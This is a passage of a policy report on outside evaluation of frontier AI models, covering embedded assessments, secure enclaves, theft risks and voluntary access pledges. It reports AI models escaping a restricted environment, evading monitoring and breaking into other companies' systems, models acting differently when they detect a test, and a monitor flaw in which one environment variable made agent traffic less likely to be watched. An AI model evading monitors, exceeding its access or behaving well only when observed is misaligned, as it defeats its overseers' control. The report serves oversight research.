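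More time doesn't help much with models that behave differently when they detect a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behavior. Running the same artificial test more times could produce only more good behavior. Evaluators can make their scenarios more realistic and read the model's chain of thought for signs that it suspects a test, but records of ordinary work inside the company are probably more useful. Real tasks, such as fixing a bug, contain fewer cues that the model is being tested, and the records show how it behaved before the evaluators arrived.

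Those records would also cover models that no outsider has tested yet. In July 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI models escaped a restricted environment, evaded monitoring and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during cyber evaluations, and a similar case at Meta became public in August. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces such incidents to weaknesses in the developers' internal monitoring and containment. To catch such weaknesses in time, evaluators would need to examine both a new model and the controls on it before the developer starts using the model widely inside the company.

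The shortage of qualified evaluators makes all of this harder. AISI's own pause on its highest-risk cyber tests was still in effect on 22 September, when the three new models launched, so it could not have run those tests on them beforehand even with access. CAISI also lacks permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's May article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Better access would not add staff, but existing evaluators could do more if developers gave notice of their launch schedules, because they could then prepare for several models arriving at once. Standard contracts would also save them from negotiating the same terms each time.

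Finally, evaluators may be unable to publish the evidence for their conclusions. In November 2026, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, and METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers could not judge whether METR had chosen the right one.

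Publishing every report in full would be a mistake, since a report on a broken safeguard could show attackers how to bypass it. The government and the developer could agree before the test on narrow grounds for redaction, and the full report could go to officials or directors who can act on it.

### Evaluators on the developer's premises

Several of these problems arise because the evaluator sees one model, briefly, from outside. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get access like an employee's to internal systems, staff and documents, and they usually work in the developer's offices. They can watch how the company uses its models, ask an engineer why a monitor works as it does, and follow up on a surprising answer the same day. The developer can also show them more, because sensitive material stays on its own equipment.

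METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic. The staff member found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In one, changing a single environment variable (a setting that programs read as they run) caused the system to misclassify the agents' traffic, making it much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator with only an account on the finished model would have had almost no chance of finding it.

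The next assessment showed that working on site does not guarantee good access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could ask how OpenAI had assembled its data and request more complete transcripts, but they could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to delegate substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

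*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends a more ambitious arrangement, in which evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. They would see whatever the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers see, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing any request. Serious concerns that the company left unresolved would go to its board and, if other mechanisms failed, to a government body. At a minimum, the assessments would cover how the company monitors and restricts its internal agents, and whether its models behave as intended throughout their lifecycle.

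Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to host evaluators. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. All the evaluators they have named are private bodies, so neither announcement puts AISI or CAISI staff inside a developer.

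| Evaluator and host | Staff and time | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Monitoring of internal agents |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Six days | Models' conduct in the Hugging Face incident |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people | Risks from Anthropic's models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people, four months | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control |
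| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| METR at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Not stated | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Not stated | Analysis of models' internals during training |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access, but the pilots do not provide it. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests and many transcripts. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, but the safety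 committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

Access to staff is another weak point. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees. Even Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI replied that no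 standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Anthropic's arrangement appears broader. METR's team has company equipment and workspace, but Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). That power can matter a great deal, as the heavily redacted November report shows. More than 100 researchers and others have signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for redactions to be temporary and made only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. The signatories also ask for protection against retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

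Other developers have not gone as far. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signaled general support for on-site evaluators, and according to the open letter, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also called for them. Their support does not settle who may enter, when, or what they may see. In December the six companies in the White House accord, which include Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. An auditor need not work on site or have an employee's access. The deadline covers only the hiring, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

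## Protecting weights, code and state secrets during inspection

Developers often cite security as a reason to limit evaluators' access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) say in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that this is partly because nobody has properly mapped the risks of each kind of access. Their paper, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, had Google's support and covers private evaluators, not government regulators. Government evaluators pose most of the same risks and also have their own secrets to protect.

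### What could leak, and to whom

A hostile state would gain most from the weights, since whoever holds them can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Sella Nevo, an expert on AI model theft, said in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that theft might advance an attacker by years. A thief who took the helpful-only version that evaluators use would not need to remove the refusals.

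A competitor could learn a lot without the weights. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A model's log-probabilities can also reveal its size and parts of its architecture, and a rival can train its own model on another model's answers, a method known as distillation. Chains of thought are valuable for distillation. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security firm Xint described a flaw at OpenAI that had let its researchers move such reasoning between models, which could make distillation cheaper. Developers therefore have a reason to guard the chain of thought, even though evaluators need it to make sense of a poor score.

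A press leak about what an unreleased model can do could embarrass the developer and alert its rivals. A leak of the weaknesses evaluators had found in the model's filters would be more dangerous, because attackers could exploit them.

The government's main secret is its test questions. A cyber test might include a software flaw that only an intelligence agency knows about, and a biology test might contain hazardous information. A developer that sees the questions could also train on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make the model's later scores unreliable.

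### Interfaces, reading rooms and legal duties

The simplest and most common protection is to keep the model on the developer's computers and let evaluators use it through an interface. The developer decides which functions to offer, and can include white-box tools without letting anyone download the weights. The drawback for the government is that its prompts arrive on the developer's servers as readable text. Developers can promise not to store them, but an evaluator can't easily check that they have kept the promise. Google long relied on such promises and on contracts, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026).

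On-site inspection suits material that the developer would not send out, such as training code. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries, including document review rooms, escorts, accounts that expire automatically and bans on connecting outside devices to a wireless network. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive items to only some of the auditors, or having an AI system summarize documents that no outsider may read. METR's work at Anthropic shows that on-site inspection is practical. Inspecting on site makes files hard to carry off, but inspectors will still remember what they read. The AI summaries are only a proposal, and auditors would have to trust whoever ran the system.

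Vetting can screen out some people who might sell secrets or handle them carelessly. Evaluators can also divide the work so that no one person sees everything. Governments have an advantage in vetting because they already run security clearance systems, but a clearance can take months, which is too slow when evaluators need a specialist within a week.

Confidentiality duties give the people who pass vetting a reason to keep quiet. Private evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and a developer can sue over a breach, while officials can face criminal charges. Under the US Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's secrets without authority can go to prison for up to a year and must be dismissed. Britain's National Security Act 2023 sets a maximum prison sentence of 14 years for unauthorised disclosure of trade secrets to benefit a foreign power. The EU also has confidentiality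 rules for its officials. Legal penalties probably work better against gossip and carelessness than against espionage, since no court can retrieve weights that a foreign government has copied.

### Agreed answers and sealed computers

OpenMined, a non-profit, makes software called PySyft that lets outsiders analyze private data without receiving a copy. An outsider writes a program using fake data in the same format as the real data. The owner reads and approves the program, then runs it on the real data, and the outsider receives only the agreed results. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2023 project in which outside researchers studied data from the video platform Dailymotion in this way.

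This protects the server's owner but not the outsider, because the owner can still see everything the outsider sends to it. When both sides have secrets, they need a computer that neither can look inside, which a secure enclave is meant to provide. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a key that software cannot read, so even the company that owns the machine sees only scrambled data. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software the enclave is running. Before sending anything, both sides can check the fingerprint to make sure this is the software they agreed on.

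OpenMined tested a secure enclave with AISI and Anthropic in 2024, using Nvidia's H100 chip. Neither side risked a real secret, because GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for AISI's questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the two sides took 28 minutes to agree on a computation and run it, and spent only 71 seconds of that time waiting for the computers. The external researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a real test.

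The first test with real secrets on both sides came in 2026, when AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, and Singapore's AI safety institute each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. The pilot shows that a large developer's lawyers and security staff will accept such an arrangement, which the 2024 trial could not show. But the pilot was an easy case in some ways, because the model was small and already on the market, and Google owned both the model and the cloud computers.

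### How to run a white-box test without copying the weights

Suppose AISI wants to know whether a new model is sandbagging on questions about biological weapons. It has 1,000 secret questions and plans to use a probe to look for signs of sandbagging in the model's activations. The steps below adapt the procedure in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the Google pilot. That pilot tested the model's responses, so the probe is an addition.

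1. AISI and the developer agree that one score per question will leave the enclave, and nothing else.
2. The developer supplies a mock model that has the same inputs and outputs as the real one but meaningless weights. AISI uses it to write and debug its program. A probe has to be fitted to a particular model, so the program will train the probe inside the enclave.
3. One side rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave. This side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
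4. Each side gets the signed fingerprint from the chip and compares it with the fingerprint of the software it expects. If they differ, it sends nothing.
5. Both sides submit their programs, which run only if both approve. Either side can black out lines that contain trade secrets, as long as those lines use only functions from an agreed list. None of the listed functions can send data out of the enclave.
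6. The developer sends the weights and AISI sends the questions, both over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
7. The model processes the questions, the probe scores the activations, and AISI receives the scores. The enclave then shuts down, and the chip destroys the memory key.

AISI receives about four kilobytes of numbers. The weights of a trillion-weight model take up 500 million times as much space, so even a program secretly designed to smuggle them out could extract almost none of them. The agreement in step 1 matters as much as the encryption. If AISI could take the raw activations, it would get about two megabytes per token from a model with 100 layers and 10,000 activations per layer. A million tokens would produce two terabytes, as much data as the weights themselves, and a rival could learn a good deal from it.

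Both sides still have to trust the hardware. The chip's manufacturer and the cloud company could defeat the protection by working together, and outsiders cannot rebuild the chip's lowest-level software to check it. Researchers have also found ways to attack earlier enclaves. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes the difficulty of auditing the hardware as the biggest problem. That difficulty would matter more between rival states than between AISI and an American company.

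AISI also can't tell from the enclave whether the developer loaded the right model. A dishonest developer could supply a better-behaved version, and its blacked-out code would still pass the check in step 5. To help detect this, the enclave could record a fingerprint of the weights, which an inspector could compare with the model the developer later releases. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a related system, in which the enclave signs the test results and users can verify them through a public registry.

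### What is in use and what is still a prototype

Interfaces, on-site work, approval of individual staff and confidentiality agreements have all been part of real evaluations of frontier models. Enclaves have protected real secrets only in the 2026 pilots, and the white-box version exists only as a design.

Scale is the main technical obstacle. The Google pilot used machines with a single H100, but the largest models run on many chips, and the timing of messages between chips could reveal details of the model. Long tests of AI agents would be awkward too. To run "The Last Ones" in an enclave, for example, AISI would have to either put the whole simulated company network inside the enclave or open a carefully limited connection between the two.

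Cost and speed seem to be smaller problems. *Attestable Audits* describes a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which have no graphics chips, and reports that tests there cost 2.2 times as much as on an ordinary processor. In the 2026 report, Trask and colleagues say the H100's enclave slows computation by less than 5 percent. WhatsApp already uses similar hardware to run AI features on private messages. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns that the fingerprint protects only what it covers, so an enclave should never rely on data the fingerprint leaves out.

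NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has a research agreement with OpenMined to develop evaluations that protect both AI developers and the owners of test data. The results are meant to inform voluntary standards and may give government evaluators better tools.

### Is every inspector another route for theft?

Giving outsiders access to AI models has led to security breaches before. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers copies of its LLaMA model, and the full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 a group of unauthorized users reached Claude Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. A government evaluator could also lose a copy of a model or an account password, though neither of these cases involved one.

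The RUSI paper found that the industry has no standard procedure for withdrawing access, so evaluators may keep it long after they finish, as reported in Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. According to the paper, permission to change a model's internals is particularly dangerous because an intruder could use it to corrupt the model without anyone noticing. This is a reason for caution about fine-tuning, but a developer can avoid most of the danger by letting evaluators fine-tune a separate copy and deleting it afterwards.

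Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian in October 2026 that the developers' security would not "prevent an adversarial country from stealing the models" (quoted in Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

Later reporting supports him. The Financial Times reported on 4 December that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Its sources placed both companies at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop a government's hackers. Even a startup, Hacktron, got into OpenAI without an inspector's access. It took over two employees' accounts in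 July, as Harjas (2026) recounts in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*.

If Irving is right, keeping inspectors out would not keep the weights safe from a determined state, but inspectors could still add risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's own weaknesses create a 50 percent chance of theft in a given year, and that inspection opens a separate route with a 2 percent chance. The total rises to 51 percent. If the developer then cut its own risk to 5 percent, the same inspection would raise the total to 6.9 percent, and more than a quarter of that risk would come from the inspection. OpenAI and Anthropic are now hiring from US intelligence to counter state espionage, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). As developers improve their security, evaluators will need to improve theirs.

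Irving was also talking only about states stealing models, not about whether an indiscreet auditor might pass a training method to a competitor or whether a government's computers are safer than a developer's.

The theft objection is a good argument against giving a government its own copies of the weights. A single building that held several developers' models would be a very attractive target, and a thief would need to break in only once. The objection is much weaker when the weights stay with the developer or go only into an enclave. Someone who took over an evaluator's account could misuse the model until the developer noticed, but could not simply steal the weights.

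## The voluntary agreements and how far they have been kept

Outside the EU, developers' agreements to share their models have mostly been voluntary pledges. Companies and governments made seven notable pledges between November 2023 and December 2026, and the wording did not get steadily stronger. The American institute received the clearest promises of access, in August 2024 and May 2026. The two most recent documents, from September and December 2026, contain no promises to government evaluators.

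### Early promises in London, Bletchley and Seoul

Britain's access began with a promise that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced on the companies' behalf at London Tech Week in June 2023. He said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give Britain "early or priority access" to models for research and safety purposes. He did not define the phrase, and the "or" would allow a company to give officials generous access to a model only after its public release.

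The Bletchley Park summit that November produced two documents. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which only encouraged developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency". The next day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI agreed on a statement about testing. According to the British government's summary, governments and developers both had "a crucial role to play" in testing new models, before and after release. A company could accept that and still refuse to hand over a particular model, and the statement set no penalty for refusing.

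Sixteen companies made the more detailed Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. They included the large American developers, Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to say in it which risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the intolerable level.

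The wording on outside testing is much looser. Companies should consider, "as appropriate", the results of evaluations by independent evaluators, their home governments and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". They should also explain "how, if at all," outsiders help to assess the risks, so a company can honor that part by saying that outsiders are not involved.

The reference to home governments also left AISI in a weak position. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so AISI is most naturally read as one of the other bodies, whose involvement depends on the US government's view of them. This hardly mattered in 2024, when the British and American institutes worked closely together, but it mattered a great deal two years later.

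### The American agreements and the executive order

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST announced that the institute would receive access to "major new models from each company prior to and following their public release". This improved on Seoul by establishing who would get access, to what, and roughly when. The announced terms did not specify how long before release access would start or whether the institute would get versions without safeguards, and a company could decide that a modest update was not "major". The institute planned to work with its British counterpart, AISI, on feedback to the companies, so AISI also benefited from agreements it had not signed.

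CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI extended the arrangement to at least five developers. These agreements are also voluntary, so a developer that stopped cooperating would face no penalty.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, instructed federal agencies to offer developers a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before release. The order also provided for a cybersecurity clearinghouse, stronger defenses for the agencies themselves and more hiring, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. In January 2025, on his first day back in office, Trump had revoked an order in which President Biden required developers to report the results of their own safety tests. The new order, which PPC Land calls "a full circle", differs from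 Biden's because it invites developers to let the government run its own tests.

The framework that officials finished in August was still unpublished in September, so outsiders could not check whether a developer was following it. A developer that declines the review breaks no rule, but the June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that refusing could hurt it.

### What the White House accord promises

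Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but was not among the six. The accord also seems to be called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", the name Duball uses in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

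The text fills a single page, plus a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of controls and audits:

- Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended) during training and use, and make sure that the models do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
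- An independent external "auditor or evaluator" should assess whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board should oversee the arrangement and receive reports from the internal and external auditors.

The third layer implies access for some outside evaluator, but not necessarily for a government. A company could perhaps choose a public body such as CAISI or AISI, but neither could require it to do so, and private auditors are the more likely choice.

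The auditor's task is also narrower than a government evaluator's. A company could have an auditor check that its controls work without letting anyone test what the model could do in an attacker's hands. The reports go to the company's own directors, and Mascellino mentions no duty to share them with the government or the public. Mascellino also mentions no right to see weights or code. An auditor might well need to read the monitoring software to judge whether it works, as the obscure flaw that METR found at Anthropic suggests. Under the accord, the auditor would have to negotiate for that access.

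In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution". The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", whereas David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that is usually wary of regulation, published *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. In it, Londono (2026) welcomed the document as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

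The White House's AI task force has set several deadlines. Companies must hire auditors and launch internal safety teams by the end of December, and they must establish internal controls and independent review committees by 31 January 2027, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The auditors are therefore due a month before the controls they are supposed to assess, although most of these companies already have some controls. LaCasse adds that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

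### What the Dumfries House Principles promise

King Charles III met AI leaders at Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland, in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private talks on international affairs, then developed ten principles in confidential discussions and published them on 4 December. According to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), participants came from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other technology companies, and from government, universities and charities.

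Reports conflict on whether anyone signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, describes several of the companies as signatories. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the five-page document has no list of signatories. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* relays an account in which royal sources called the companies' involvement "voluntary support" and not formal endorsement. The last two are fairly weak sources, but their version better fits the foundation's announcement, which mentions people who contributed to the principles and not companies that adopted them. OpenAI's George Osborne said only that his company welcomed the principles.

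Three of the ten headings, as given in Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), have some bearing on testing: "Prudence at the frontier is common sense", "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable" and "AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design". None of the ten mentions an evaluator, public or private, or access to weights or code. The more specific passages deal with other matters. For example, people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security, and decisions to kill or convict must stay with a human.

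The document refers to "potential existential risks", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), but that phrase is hard to read as a promise of access. "Transparent by design" is slightly stronger, because a government could cite it when asking to test a model, but the developer could reply that it had already been transparent by publishing a summary of its own tests. The foundation's announcement mentions testing only in a comment by Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, who includes it among the things engineers must do to put the principles into practice.

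The foundation said its aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system". Constantin (2026) explains in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* that it offers values and limits against which companies and governments can judge their own choices. Thesis9 sees some indirect value in the principles, because campaigners and regulators can quote them to a company that ignores them. That could work for the right of appeal, since anyone can point to a product that lacks one, but it would do little for evaluators, who have no promise to quote.

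The table compares the seven pledges. As far as the published wording goes, none of them promises an evaluator a developer's weights or code.

| Pledge | Who made it | Who would do the testing | Access before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley testing statement, November 2023 | A group of governments and leading developers | Governments and developers | A shared role in testing, with no promise about any model |
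| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | Independent evaluators, home governments, bodies those governments approve | "As appropriate" |
| US memoranda, August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic | The US institute | Yes, for major new models |
| CAISI agreements, May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | CAISI | Yes |
| Executive order, June 2026 | President Trump, with developers free to take part | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days if the developer takes part |
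| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies and President Trump | An external auditor or evaluator | None promised, and the auditor checks the company's controls |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Contributors from companies, government and elsewhere, with no confirmed signatories | Nobody specified | None promised |

### How developers kept the early promises

The Bletchley statement had little effect at first. In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not let AISI test their latest models before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies facing burdensome requirements in every jurisdiction, and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

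Clark had a point, because AISI was only a few months old and nobody had yet worked out a routine for giving it unreleased models. Clegg's objection is harder to accept, because Meta had endorsed the Bletchley statement alongside several governments and so knew that more than one of them might want to test its models.

Access improved quickly after that. Anthropic let AISI test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and AISI shared the results with the American institute. By the end of the year the two institutes had jointly tested an upgraded version of that model and OpenAI's o1, both before release, and had published reports on them. The American memoranda of August 2024 probably helped, but they cannot be the only reason, since Anthropic was cooperating with AISI before it signed one.

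The testing also continued after the change of government in Washington, and there is good evidence that it was more than a formality. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that the company had fixed them within one business day.

Google's record is more mixed. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, and published one a few weeks later. Google explained that the first release had been "experimental". That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including AISI, had examined the model. But Time magazine reported that AISI had received the model only after its public release.

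Late access may not have broken the Seoul commitments, because the companies had promised to assess risks before deployment but to use outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Google gave AISI early access to its next major model, Gemini 3, in November 2025, and signed a research memorandum with the institute the following month. The letter may have influenced Google, but the company had worked with AISI before and might have done the same without it.

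Other disputes have been about whether a pledge applied at all. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies an important model, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a system card and published one in August. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Both cases were failures to report, and they do not show that either company refused access to an evaluator. But as long as a company decides for itself which models are "frontier", "major" or "experimental", it can also exclude a model from a promise of access without admitting a breach.

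The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework was much easier to check, because it had a deadline. In December 2025, ten months after that deadline, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks; twenty had made the commitment. When a promise is vaguer, companies can deliver less than it suggested, as happened with Altman's offer of employee-like access.

### The dispute over AISI's access in 2026

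A government caused the most serious interruption. In September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. Its announcement said that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible.

On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI launched three more models that AISI reportedly had not tested. Trump and Burnham met the same day at the United Nations in New York. In a speech there, Burnham committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely.

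Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model.

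A senior American official, explaining the policy to Politico, said the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official also said that the developers were "American companies" and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

The security argument has some merit. If a new model can find flaws that no earlier model could, American agencies would want to use it on their own systems first. But this does not explain why AISI could not test at the same time, unless officials thought that AISI might leak the model or its findings, a concern Stan does not mention. The claim about standing policy is also hard to reconcile with AISI's tests of Mythos Preview in April and a newer version in May. It could still be true if American agencies had finished with each version before AISI received it.

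The order of testing matters. Suppose a developer gives American agencies a model 30 days before launch, they use all 30 days, and AISI gets the model only when they finish. Although nobody had forbidden AISI to test the model, it would receive it on the day the public did and lose all of its pre-release testing.

Anthropic appears to have complied, according to Politico. It declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Kelly asked both companies for confirmation but had received no reply when his article appeared. Anthropic's statement about working with the US government on wider access is therefore the closest either company came to a public explanation at the time.

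It is doubtful whether the companies broke a pledge by withholding the models, although doing so clearly went against the spirit of the "early or priority access" that Sunak had announced in 2023. The Bletchley statement promised no particular model to anyone, and the Seoul commitments allow a company to defer to its home government about which foreign bodies are suitable. Britain had also signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, which covered cooperation on AI security but created no legal duty.

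The White House accord did not help. The six companies signed it on 29 September, while the request was still in force, and none of its four layers includes a role for AISI.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, so that American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the White House. Reuters asked Trump's representatives and both companies for comment and got no immediate response, according to The Straits Times. The administration does not seem to have explained the change publicly. Two days earlier its task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, which Reuters took as a sign that Trump was becoming less hostile to binding requirements. The two decisions may be connected, but the only evidence for this is their timing.

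This episode is usually said to have lasted 17 days, from Politico's report of the request to the Telegraph's report of its reversal. AISI was without access for longer, because Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1. The practical damage is hard to judge. AISI's own pause ruled out its riskiest cyber tests anyway, but with access it could have run others, such as tests of safeguards and of whether the models behave as intended.

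The administration withdrew its objection, but it did not require any company to submit a model to AISI, and it could object again. On 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's report, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a plan to develop better safety practices together with developers. In it, AISI wrote that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". That is to be expected, since AISI is not a regulator. An evaluator that needs companies' consent for every test would also have a reason not to antagonise them.

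### Where pledges worked and where goodwill did

Under voluntary arrangements, government evaluators have tested many of the most important models since mid-2024, often before release, and have found flaws that companies then fixed. OpenAI and Anthropic went on giving evaluators unreleased models, some without safeguards, for two years, which suggests that the pledges were more than publicity.

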